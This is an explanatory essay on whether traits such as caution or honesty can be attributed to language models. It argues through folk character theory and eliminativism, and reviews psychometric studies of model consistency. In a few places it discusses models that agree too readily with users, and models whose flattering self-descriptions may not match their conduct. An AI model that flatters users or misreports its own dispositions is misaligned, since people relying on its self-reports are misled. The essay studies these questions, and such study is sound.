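# Failed trait attributions to language models and the case for eliminativism about their character

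## What is being attributed, and the argument for giving it up

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and the people who build, test and use them describe them much as they describe one another. They call one model honest, another reckless, and another sycophantic, meaning that it agrees too readily with whoever is asking. These words name traits, which are lasting dispositions to behave in characteristic ways in the situations that call for them. Everybody attributes traits to other people and uses them to predict and explain what those people do. The rarely stated assumptions behind this practice make up folk character theory.

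Researchers have tested such descriptions of models in many experiments, and many of the descriptions have failed. Questionnaire scores change when the experimenter rewords the questions. Models describe themselves poorly, and their choices don't match the values they state. One response is that folk character theory is false of language models and that people should stop applying it to them. This is a form of eliminativism, which philosophers have mostly debated in relation to human beliefs and desires. The other response is to keep the traits and fix how people measure, name or locate them.

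Suppose an office manager is about to let a model tidy the company's shared files, and a colleague tells her, "This model is cautious." Because of that one word, she will expect the model to ask before it deletes a folder, and to ask again next week in the same situation. She will also expect it to be cautious in other work, for instance by warning her before it emails every client, or by hedging if she asks whether a contract is enforceable. If it stops halfway through a job to check with her, she will explain this by its caution. She will probably also expect it to call itself careful if she asks, and if it says it always makes a backup first, she will expect to find the backup.

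### What "this model" refers to

Whether she is right depends partly on what the adjective is meant to describe, and to see the options, we need to know roughly how developers make a model. They start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Both timid and foolhardy people wrote that text, so the pretrained network can continue a text in either manner. In post-training, the developers adjust the weights further, using sample answers to imitate and a reward for answers that human or automatic judges prefer, until the network answers by default as a helpful assistant. After that, the weights usually stay fixed.

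The system prompt and the temperature still vary from one use to the next. The system prompt is text that the company offering the model places before the user's first message. It may tell the model to keep its answers short or to play a swaggering pirate. The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The network gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program draws a token at random with probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, the program nearly always picks the token with the highest score, and a higher $T$ makes the probabilities more equal. The same question can therefore get different answers even when the model, system prompt and temperature stay the same.

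Several things could be the bearer of the trait, the thing that is cautious. It could be the trained weights, in which case caution should appear under any prompt. It could be the default assistant, the manner that post-training produces when no prompt asks for another. It could be a prompted persona, since the same weights can produce a reckless pirate and a careful assistant. Or it could be a single conversation, which may develop a manner of its own. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to consider the conversation as a bearer. In some contexts the truthfulness of the models tested stayed steady over a conversation, and in others it mirrored the model's earlier behavior in that conversation. This question seldom comes up with people, because a person has one body and one life history.

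### Five commitments of folk character theory

In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, John Doris (2002) argues that to attribute a trait to someone is to say that, in conditions that call for the matching behaviour, they will show it with a probability markedly above chance. He does not require the behaviour every time, because a single lapse would then refute the attribution. Slightly above chance is not enough either, since a soldier who stands firm only that often is not brave. Doris grants that "markedly" is imprecise but thinks it has to be, because the standard differs from trait to trait. A loyal person may have to keep faith almost without exception, while a compassionate person may need to act on only some of the opportunities for compassion.

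Doris also restricts what counts as evidence of a trait. Sociable behaviour at a party where practically everyone is sociable is weak evidence of extraversion, and situations that make the behaviour somewhat hard provide better evidence. By that standard, if nearly every model declines to explain how to make nerve gas, a model that declines has not shown that it is cautious. Checking before a deletion when the user has said to hurry is better evidence of caution.

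The office manager's expectations correspond to five commitments:

1. Persistence: the trait shows again when the same kind of situation recurs.
2. Breadth: it shows across situations that differ from one another but all call for it.
3. Prediction and explanation: knowing of the trait helps others foresee what its owner will do, and the trait is part of why the owner does it.
4. Self-knowledge: the owner roughly knows that it has the trait.
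5. Agreement of word and deed: what the owner professes roughly matches what it does.

Doris calls persistence "stability" and breadth "consistency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates them with temperance. A temperate woman eats moderately every time she goes to a restaurant, which is persistence. She is also moderate at home, in airports, alone and among friends, and in drink as well as food, which is breadth. Someone could have persistence without breadth, for example by eating moderately at restaurants for forty years but drinking too much at home. Doris adds the assumption that good traits tend to come with other good traits and bad ones with bad. Because this assumption is about how traits cluster, a person can reject it and still call a model cautious.

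Ordinary people hold views of this kind. Church and Katigbak (2005), in *Investigating implicit trait theories across cultures*, measured lay beliefs in the United States, Australia, Mexico and the Philippines. They asked whether traits last, whether behaviour stays consistent across situations, whether traits can be used to predict what people will do, and whether a few instances are enough to infer a trait. The beliefs had much the same structure in all four countries, but Americans held them more strongly than Mexicans and Filipinos, who put more weight on context, such as a person's roles and relationships. Folk character theory thus comes in stronger and weaker versions, and evidence against the American version may count less against the weaker ones. Westra, in *Character and theory of mind*, draws on decades of social psychology and neuroscience to argue that people use traits, as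 well as beliefs and desires, to predict and interpret behaviour.

Three of the five commitments, persistence, breadth and prediction, come close to being what the word "trait" means. If a man's generosity did not recur, belonged to no particular kind of situation and helped nobody predict what he would do next, "generous" would have nothing to describe. Self-knowledge and agreement of word and deed are less essential. People who call someone a hypocrite or a self-deceiver are still applying folk character theory. If a stingy man thinks himself generous, nobody takes his mistake as proof that he has no character.

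These looser commitments still affect what counts as evidence for a trait. Doris separates traits of personality, such as introversion, from traits of character, such as honesty, which involve values. An introvert may well dislike being retiring, but an honest person is honest because she values being straightforward, and Doris expects her to express something like that value when pressed to explain what she did. If a model could not sensibly explain why it told the truth, that would count a little against calling it honest and hardly at all against calling it terse.

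Hypocrisy also can't excuse every mismatch between what a model says and what it does. A hypocrite's actions follow a pattern, even though it isn't the one he professes. If a model professes caution but acts carefully on some days and rashly on others, with no rule that anyone can find, calling it a hypocrite explains nothing, because its behavior lacks persistence too.

### How researchers measure a trait

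Psychologists have tools for checking such claims about people, and researchers have applied many of them to models. The most common is the personality inventory, a questionnaire of short statements, such as "I think before I act", that the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite tendency ("I rush into things"), so the scorer reverses those ratings, turning a 2 into a 4, before averaging. The best-known inventories measure the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified these broad dimensions by looking at which descriptions of people tend to go together. When respondents rate themselves, the inventory is a form of self-report, so it depends on self-knowledge, which folk character theory treats as optional.

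To check whether two sets of scores are related, researchers compute a correlation, $r = \mathrm{cov}(x,y)/(s_x s_y)$, which is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. If people who score high on caution tend to take fewer risks in a gambling task, the correlation is negative. If caution scores have no linear relation to risk-taking in the task, it is near zero.

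Researchers use correlations to check a measure's reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can test it by giving the same questionnaire twice, or by checking whether people's answers agree across statements written to capture one trait. Validity is how well the measure captures what it is meant to measure, and the usual proof is that it predicts behaviour. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, but it cannot be valid without being reliable, because a number that varies at random cannot track anything else.

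These statistics were developed for samples of many people who differ from one another. A single model doesn't provide such a sample, so researchers have to question it many times, vary its prompt or compare it with other models. A correlation across models describes how models differ, but it doesn't establish whether any one of them has a settled character.

Researchers can also skip self-report and score behaviour directly. Ward and colleagues define a trait measure as a function $m$ that takes a list of contexts and responses and returns a score, $m(\langle (c_0,r_0),\dots,(c_n,r_n)\rangle) = s$. A model has the trait $s$ consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation of its scores from $s$ is small. In one demonstration, they drew 100 yes-or-no questions from a set designed to elicit anti-LGBTQ views, put them to several OpenAI models, took the percentage of hostile answers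 as the score, and repeated this 100 times. Of the models tested, which included GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave the fewest hostile answers and its scores varied the least.

A definition like this covers persistence, and breadth as far as the questions range, but it does not require self-knowledge. A steady score does not mean that the individual answers are steady. A program that answered by tossing a coin would score close to 50 per cent every time, with a standard deviation of only 5 points over 100 questions, even though its answer to any single question would vary at random. Doris's requirement that the probability be markedly above chance rules out attributing a character to such a program.

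### Eliminativism and its model, phlogiston

An eliminativist about some kind of thing holds that it does not exist. The best-known modern case for eliminativism about beliefs and desires is Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). Churchland argues first that everyday psychology is a theory, with laws so familiar that nobody states them. For example, someone who fears that it will rain wants it not to rain, and someone who hopes for something is pleased to find that it has happened. Words such as "belief" get their meaning from their place in this network of laws, as theoretical terms do in physics. A theory can be false even if it seems obvious to the people who hold it. People who look inward and find beliefs may be as wrong as people who looked up at night and saw the sphere of the heavens turn.

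Churchland then argues that the theory has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn, it has barely improved since Sophocles, and it does not fit with neuroscience or the rest of biology. People also apply it to fewer things than they once did. They used to mean it literally when they called the wind angry or the river generous, but over two or three thousand years they have stopped describing anything except the higher animals this way. Calling a language model cautious reverses that trend. Churchland concedes that the theory's failures do not yet show that it is false, but he thinks they show that it is superficial and make its falsehood a serious possibility.

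*Matter and Consciousness* (Churchland, 1984) gives phlogiston as an example of how such a theory ends. Chemists once held that burning wood and rusting iron give off this spiritlike substance, the wood quickly and the iron slowly. They later learned that both processes take in oxygen from the air. Chemists could not keep phlogiston as a rough first description of oxygen, because the old theory had the exchange backwards, so they dropped it. Physicists also dropped caloric, the fluid they had thought flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, once they understood heat as the motion of molecules.

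Many mistaken theories are corrected without anyone concluding that their subject doesn't exist. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they gave up much of what people had believed about light, but they didn't conclude that there is no light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light with demons, since modern accounts of mental disorder contain nothing that anyone could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit. The two cases differ in how much of the old description still fits something in the new theory. Eliminativism about models' traits claims that a model's caution is like phlogiston, which doesn't exist, rather than like light, which exists but which people had a lot to learn about.

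A milder doctrine is also called eliminativism. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued that a scientific psychology should not sort mental states by what they are about, which is how everyday talk sorts beliefs. He objected that such sorting is vague, ignores differences that affect what a state causes, and breaks down for small children and the mentally ill. But a category can be useless to science and still have members, as Stich recognised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds, which exist even though botanists have no use for a category that depends on what gardeners dislike. It favours reserving the word "eliminativism" for the stronger claim that a category has no members. Both claims are relevant to language models. "Cautious" might describe nothing at all, or it might group together real behaviours that have little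 to do with each other.

The eliminativism considered here is about traits, which are distinct from beliefs. Philosophers drawn to situationism, the view that situations explain human behaviour far better than broad traits do, can reject broad character traits and still accept beliefs and desires. Someone who doubts that a language model believes anything can still find that it reliably asks before deleting files. Consciousness is a further question. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) mention the denial of conscious states in a footnote to *What is folk psychology?* as another species of eliminativism. Evidence about whether a model stays cautious from Monday to Friday will not settle whether it feels anything.

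Eliminativism about the traits of models does not require giving up the traits of people. Churchland remarks that everyday psychology looks tolerable when applied to normal brains but fails conspicuously with damaged ones, much as Newtonian mechanics fails near the speed of light. A language model differs far more than an injured human does from the people the theory was developed to explain. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics to build bridges, and folk character theory could likewise be good enough for people even if it is hopeless for models.

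### The argument applied to language models

Stich and Ravenscroft break eliminativism about beliefs into four claims. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory; that theory is seriously mistaken; a mature science of the mind will not mention such states; and the states do not exist. They find the relations among the claims murky. Friends and foes of the position alike often pass from "the theory is mistaken" to "its objects do not exist" as though nothing more were needed. An argument about language models should put that step in plain view:

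1. If folk character theory is true of language models, their behaviour will show certain regularities: their traits will persist, extend across relevantly similar situations and support predictions, and what models say about themselves and their values will roughly match.
2. Systematic tests do not find these regularities.
3. The best explanation of their absence is that language models have no traits.
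4. So, probably, language models have no traits.
5. So people should stop describing language models by traits.

Premise 1 assumes that folk character theory makes claims. Stich and Ravenscroft's main worry about the debate over beliefs is that "folk psychology" is ambiguous on this point. It can mean the theory implicit in everyday talk, or whatever inside people's heads produces their predictions. On some accounts, the latter asserts nothing and so cannot be false. The five commitments belong to the theory implicit in everyday talk, so they can be false even if the office manager has never put them into words and forms her expectations in some other way.

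One way of protecting the theory removes all its content. Churchland (1981) imagines a late defender of alchemy responding to the new chemistry. Alchemists had explained why metals shine, and why they melt when heated, by the presence of a spirit called mercury. The defender now says that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, melt and so on, and that alchemy is basically all right because metals do these things. Churchland objects that this defence would have been just as plausible whatever spirits the alchemists had believed in. Defining a model's caution as whatever pattern its behaviour turns out to have protects the theory in the same way, and premise 1 then predicts nothing. A behavioural definition like that of Ward and colleagues can avoid this problem, provided that researchers fix the measure beforehand and the scores could have turned out scattered.

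Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it may be true of some commitments and false of others. Because persistence, breadth and prediction are central, experimental evidence that they are missing supports the argument far more than evidence that a model describes itself falsely. The conclusion in step 4 is also sweeping. Even Doris, writing about people, allows that a few may have the virtues and that most have dispositions tied to narrow situations.

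Step 5 follows from step 4 only if people should not talk about things that do not exist. Instrumentalists reject that premise. They hold that a term can be worth keeping because it is useful, even when it refers to nothing, and an office manager who makes fewer mistakes by thinking of her model as cautious might agree with them. Step 5 could also be right even if step 4 is wrong. This would be so if trait words were like "weed", which applies to real plants but does not name a botanical kind.

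### Other explanations of the same failures

Premise 3 compares one explanation with its rivals, of which there are at least five. Several of the rivals could be true together, and some require giving up more of folk character theory than others.

The personality inventory may be a faulty instrument, because it is designed for a respondent who reads a statement, thinks over their past and picks a number. A model might instead favour the middle of the scale or whichever option comes first, and its score would then reflect that habit rather than its caution. If so, scores should shift with the wording and order of the questions while behaviour in tasks stays steady, and a better measure should reveal the regularities that the inventory missed.

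Poor self-knowledge would look similar at first, since the questionnaire would still fail while the behaviour stayed consistent. But rewording the questions would not help, because the model lacks the information needed to answer them. The office manager's log of what the model did last month should then predict its behaviour better than its descriptions of itself. This explanation does little damage to folk character theory, which has always allowed that people can misjudge their own character, as the stingy uncle does when he thinks he is generous.

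Perhaps researchers are using the wrong trait words. "Caution" covers behaviours that go together in people, plausibly because fear or prudence causes all of them. In a model, asking before a deletion and hedging about a contract might come from separate parts of post-training and be unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel argument by Paul Griffiths that the word "emotion" covers states with different mechanisms, such as fear, which is quick and automatic, and jealousy, which depends much more on thought. If the trait words are wrong, the behaviours that people call cautious should correlate weakly across tests, and behaviours grouped in some other way, for which English may have no word, should correlate well.

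The trait may also belong to a persona, or to the model within a single conversation, rather than to the model as a whole, as the researchers assumed. If a model plays both a careful assistant and a swaggering pirate, averaging their behavior would suggest that it has no settled attitude to risk. If so, sorting the results by persona or by conversation should remove most of the inconsistency.

Finally, traits in models may be narrower than people suppose. A model might not be cautious in general and still always ask before it deletes anything from a shared folder. That is a conditional trait, of the form "in situations like S, tends to do B". Such a trait would have persistence without much breadth. The model would behave the same way each time the situation recurs, but its behaviour in a new situation would be unpredictable. This explanation keeps the trait but makes it less useful to the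 office manager, who wanted to know what the model would do in situations she had not yet seen. The more narrowly she has to define S, the closer her knowledge of the model comes to a list of what it has already done.

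## Questionnaires given to the same model many times

Of the five commitments, persistence is the easiest to test on a language model, because a model begins every conversation with no memory of the last one. An experimenter can repeat a personality inventory as often as she likes, varying one detail each time to see whether the score changes. A person who filled in the same inventory 250 times would get bored and start copying her earlier answers.

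Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million answers in this way. They used the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be lazy", and the Short Dark Triad, which has nine statements for each of three unpleasant traits: Machiavellianism (manipulation and cynicism), narcissism and psychopathy (callousness and impulsivity). The researchers showed the model one statement at a time and told it to reply with a single digit from 1 to 5, to guess if unsure and not to overthink. In most experiments they set the temperature to zero, so that the answers would change only if the text did.

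Tosato and colleagues put the questionnaire statements in 250 different orders and tried 100 rewordings of each. They compared the default assistant with prompted personas, including a Buddhist monk, a teacher and two profiles based on psychiatric criteria, one for antisocial personality and one for schizophrenia. They also switched written reasoning on and off, and presented the statements both within one running conversation and separately. The published abstract reports 25 models, all open-source, but the methods section lists 29, including two Claude models, which are not open-source. Only 23 of the 29 were used in the tests of size, rewording and conversation history. The DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models were used only in the reasoning test.

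### Reordering, rewording and reasoning

The team measured instability by the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same statement across runs. Shuffling the statements alone changed the answers. Larger models varied less, but the deviation stayed above 0.3 on the five-point scale even beyond 400 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The result above that size comes from a single 2024 model, Llama 3.1 405B, the only one that large in the size test.

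If a model answers 4 in 225 of the 250 runs and 5 in the other 25, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, and it wavers only between "agree" and "strongly agree". But an average deviation of 0.3 across the questionnaire can also include much less consistent answers. A model might give the same answer every time to seven statements in ten, while its answers to the other three scatter with a deviation of 1. It would then have no settled answer to almost a third of the questionnaire.

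Reordering the statements could affect a model only through the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, since order makes no difference when a model sees each statement alone. Compared with asking each statement separately, including this earlier text made the four models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. The four large models were the only ones in which rewording the statements added significant variation beyond what reordering caused.

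The GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models mostly gave more varied answers when they reasoned in writing first, although stopping to think can steady a person's answers. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and so reaches a different answer. Random sampling may also explain part of the effect. Reasoning models work badly at temperature zero, so the team ran this comparison at 0.6. At that temperature, a model that answers at once makes a single random draw, whereas a model that reasons first may make hundreds, any of which can change the text that follows.

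The statements themselves might have caused the variation, since it's unclear what a language model should make of "Is depressed, blue". The team therefore rewrote both inventories for models. For example, they replaced that statement with "Focuses on negative aspects", and one about saying whatever gets one's way with "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal". The answers varied about as much as before, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.286). The researchers call this a preliminary check because nobody has validated the new statements.

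Their results on personas are weaker than their abstract suggests. They report there that misaligned personas vary significantly more than the default assistant, but in the appendix the difference is significant only for the schizophrenia profile. It is not significant for the antisocial profile (p = 0.26), which is closer to what people usually mean by a misaligned AI. The monk and teacher personas varied less than the assistant.

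### From single answers to a trait score

A trait score is an average of several answers, and averaging cancels some of the scatter. Suppose that a trait has $k$ statements, that each answer has standard deviation $s$ from run to run, and that the errors in any two answers correlate at $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k s^2 + k(k-1)\,r s^2\right] = s^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k},$$

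and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{(1+(k-1)r)/k}$. With $s = 0.3$ and $k = 9$, as for each trait in the Short Dark Triad, the score has a deviation of 0.10 if the errors are independent and about 0.22 if they correlate at 0.5. If $r$ is 1, averaging does nothing and the deviation stays at 0.30.

Suppose the office manager wants the more conscientious of two models, whose long-run scores are 4.0 and 4.3, and gives each the questionnaire once. If the errors are normally distributed, she will rank the models in the wrong order about one time in sixty when $r$ is 0, and about one time in six when $r$ is 0.5.

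So a lot depends on $r$, and $r$ depends on what makes the answers vary. If an early answer stays in the conversation and shifts all the later ones in the same direction, $r$ will be high. If the model's general readiness to agree varies from run to run, an increase in it will raise the score on "Does a thorough job" and, after reverse scoring, lower it on "Tends to be lazy", so the errors will partly cancel. Tosato and colleagues measured the variability of single answers, and the figure of 0.3 is not enough by itself to show how far a trait score moves.

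Other data suggest that averages can be much more stable than individual answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires in which some statements appeared twice. When the prompts were identical, the two answers matched exactly in 70.5 per cent of cases and correlated at only 0.55. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers to 35 statements that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' two averages correlated at 0.915.

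The same distinction may explain two seemingly contradictory findings about answer options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reversed the order of the options on tests of sexism, racism and morality. Some small models then rarely gave the same answer as before. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 28 per cent of the statements on a racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 19 per cent on a sexism scale. Changing a colon to a question mark had a much smaller effect. *AuAu* (2026), which tested models for authoritarian attitudes, also reversed the options, but the models' average scores hardly changed. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.93 and differed by 0.03. Both findings can be right because the first concerns single answers from small models, while the second concerns averages over many answers, including those of much larger models.

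Averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which GPT models judged moral dilemmas. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A researcher who always used the first pair of labels could have averaged over thousands of dilemmas without noticing that the labels affected the answers.

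### Whether the architecture is to blame

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models seem to lack "the architectural foundations" for genuine behavioural consistency. Their data do not support this, because they compared only models of the same broad design, and blaming the architecture would require comparing it with another that does better. Among the models they tested, larger ones varied less, and some persona prompts reduced the variation further, which suggests that training and instructions matter a good deal.

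It is also unclear how much variation is too much. The team did not give 250 reordered questionnaires to any human. Lin cites retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for people who took a newer version of the Big Five Inventory. If people's scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.7, a retest correlation of 0.80 implies an error of $0.7\sqrt{1-0.80} \approx 0.31$ in each score, which is more than the 0.22 in the example above. The comparison favors the models, since people can change in eight weeks and a model's weights do not change when someone reorders a questionnaire. But it shows that a deviation of this size is compatible with having a character.

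The warning about safety is also stronger than the evidence supports. The team argues that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean, though rare, could appear in use as sudden shifts in behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.3, those answers would be 0.6 to 0.9 of a point from the mean, which is less than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The researchers also acknowledge that they measured models' self-reports, not their behaviour.

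The data discredit the common practice of giving a small open model a personality inventory once, in one order, and publishing the resulting profile, because that profile partly reflects the order of the statements.

### Studies in which the answers held

Several newer models look much steadier under gentler conditions. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 statements, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The answers were consistent from run to run, particularly those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Classifiers trained on some of the runs correctly identified which model had produced an unseen run 81 to 83 per cent of the time from the chosen answers alone, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Some classifiers trained in one language still identified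 the model more than 70 per cent of the time in the other. When the researchers reworded their instructions two months later, the answers of the two GPT models again changed little, while those of other models changed more.

These results would be hard to explain if the answers were arbitrary. But the design removed what had made the models' answers unstable in the larger experiment. Shao and colleagues kept the statements in a fixed order and sent each one as a separate request, so no earlier answer could influence a later one. They also asked for stable tendencies in their instructions.

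They did not make the model guess either. After up to five attempts, 13 per cent of the statements still had no usable answer, because the model refused, replied that the statement did not apply to an AI, or wrote something that matched none of the options. The share was 27 per cent for statements about emotional stability and under 4 per cent for those about dominance or cruelty. Tosato and colleagues told their models to guess, so some of the scatter they found may come from statements that a model would otherwise have declined to rate. But rewriting the statements for models did not reduce the scatter, as it should have if such statements were the main cause.

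Lin reports that the Big Five scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo held steady for about four months and across two versions of the model. But he points out that the well-known inventories are all over the internet, so a familiar statement may lead the model to repeat an answer from its training text. If so, the scores would be reproducible without measuring any disposition.

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) shows how steady self-reports can differ from what other readers see. Seven models were instructed to play people with strong, moderate or slight signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model described a typical working day and filled in a 12-item questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the persona instructions then rated the description on a matching scale. On a sample of 20 descriptions, the average ratings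 from these three models agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

Across 3,473 separate conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in self-reports, and unexplained differences between conversations accounted for 7 per cent. The self-reports also stayed stable within longer conversations. For the strong persona, the average self-report score was 28.2 after six turns and 28.4 after eighteen. Between the same two points, the raters' average score fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the strong persona and by 2.4 points for the moderate persona.

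Steady self-reports show little here, because the model can draw on the same persona description every time it fills in the form. The falling ratings are harder to interpret. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have drifted to subjects where ADHD does not show, and the raters agreed with one another less as the texts grew longer. The results without a persona are more informative. The models gave themselves an average of 14.7, not far below the moderate persona, while the raters gave the models' descriptions 2.2.

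### Agreeing with everything and looking good

A respondent can get the same score every time because of a habit unrelated to the trait being measured. Survey researchers have long worried about two such habits. Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Social desirability bias is a tendency to choose the answer that makes one look good.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured agreement bias with a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire. They took a model's average score on statements that point towards a trait, such as "I am extraverted", and subtracted its average score on opposite statements, such as "I am introverted", after reversing the latter:

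$$a = \overline{x}_{\text{forward}} - \overline{(6 - x)}_{\text{opposite}}.$$

A consistent respondent has a bias near 0. A program that always answers 5 has a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. The average among about a million people who took the questionnaire online was close to 0. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of those people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had biases of about 1.5.

A bias of 1.5 amounts to adding 0.75 to every raw answer. On a scale with seven forward statements and two opposite ones, that raises the trait score by $0.75 \times (7-2)/9 \approx 0.42$. This happens on every run, so repeating the questionnaire would never reveal the bias.

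This fault seems to have become smaller. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, audited 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as stand-ins for Lithuanian employees in a workplace survey. On average, the models were only 0.24 human standard deviations more inclined to agree than the real employees. In all 31 models checked for this, answers to opposite statements moved in opposite directions, as they should. The models differed more from people in how strongly they favoured the middle of the scale. A simulated respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, against 1.19 for a real one. Because these models were playing employees, their results may not carry over to the default assistant.

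Opposite statements can expose agreement bias but not social desirability bias. A conscientious respondent and one who only wants to look conscientious will both agree with "Does a thorough job" and disagree with "Tends to be lazy". Language models do give flattering answers. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models score higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits, often beyond the usual human range. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern across the nine models they tested.

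Post-training probably causes the tilt toward flattering answers, since it rewards answers that people like. It may have made the models considerate, which would make the flattering answers true, or it may have taught them to describe themselves as considerate without improving their conduct as much. The tilt also complicates the finding that larger models are more consistent, because answers near the end of the scale have little room to vary. Tosato and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the added consistency.

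### Whether the statements measure the human traits

Psychologists use factor analysis to check whether a set of statements measures one thing or several. The method starts from the correlations between all the statements and looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could have produced them. In the simplest version each answer, expressed in standard units, is

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + \varepsilon_i.$$

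Here $F$ is the respondent's position on the factor, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) measures how strongly statement $i$ reflects it, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. Two statements that share a factor correlate at $\lambda_i \lambda_j$, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.42. Statements from unrelated factors correlate at zero. For example, people who rate themselves talkative also tend to rate themselves outgoing, but their talkativeness is of little use in predicting whether they are disorganised. The Big Five are five clusters of traits that correlate in this way. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher infers the factors from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes beforehand which statements belong to which factor and checks how well the predicted correlations match the observed ones.

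The method needs respondents who differ, so researchers who study a single model have to manufacture the differences.

Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-statement inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under 100 personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day. Human answers to the inventory fall into five distinct groups, but the models' answers did not. On a common index of fit, which should reach 0.95, the five-factor model scored at most 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for Llama 2. It scored only 0.71 for people who had taken a similar questionnaire, so poor fit is not unique to language models. A more detailed statistical model, which gave each trait three sub-scales and allowed for agreement bias, separated people from language models more clearly. It fitted people's answers acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation never converged for the language models.

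Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and about 400 times to each of three GPT models, at temperatures between 0 and 1. The differences between runs of the same model came from chance. GPT-4 Turbo answered some statements identically on every run, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the factors were mostly arbitrary, and the first one consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, whichever trait they were meant to measure. Scores for honesty and humility correlated with scores for psychopathy at −0.57 among people but at +0.41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

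These results are weaker evidence against traits than they look. If one woman filled in an inventory 400 times and a psychologist analysed the small differences between her attempts, he would have no reason to expect the Big Five, which describe how people differ from one another. Nor would he conclude that she had no personality. If a model is a single respondent, Peereboom and colleagues were analysing the same kind of small differences. They concede that their method would then fail, but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still correlate in the usual direction. That does not follow, because whatever makes one respondent's answers vary together may have nothing to do with what makes people differ.

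Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided some of this trouble by giving each model the profiles of 100 real employees, whose own answers they had. They compared the loadings $a_i$ from a model's answers with the loadings $b_i$ from people's answers using Tucker's congruence coefficient, $\varphi = \sum a_i b_i / \sqrt{\sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2}$, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional. The program pairs the factors in whatever way gives the best match, so even unrelated loadings can score well. To find out how well, they shuffled the statement labels 500 times and recalculated the coefficient.

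| Questionnaire | Average match with people | Match expected by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | all 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

The models therefore sometimes reproduce the human structure. They did so well for work performance. The match for work engagement looks even better but is not far above chance. Models also tend to blur distinctions that people make. Two sub-scales of the same questionnaire were too closely correlated to count as separate in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for people. The researchers suggest that the model may condense a persona into a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answer every question accordingly. The older GPT models had nearly the opposite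 fault, as their answers were too weakly correlated to form sensible factors.

### Why high internal consistency can mislead

Many studies skip factor analysis and report only internal consistency, the degree to which answers to the statements on one scale go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ statements that vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$, it equals

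$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

Nine statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.79, comfortably above the customary threshold of 0.7.

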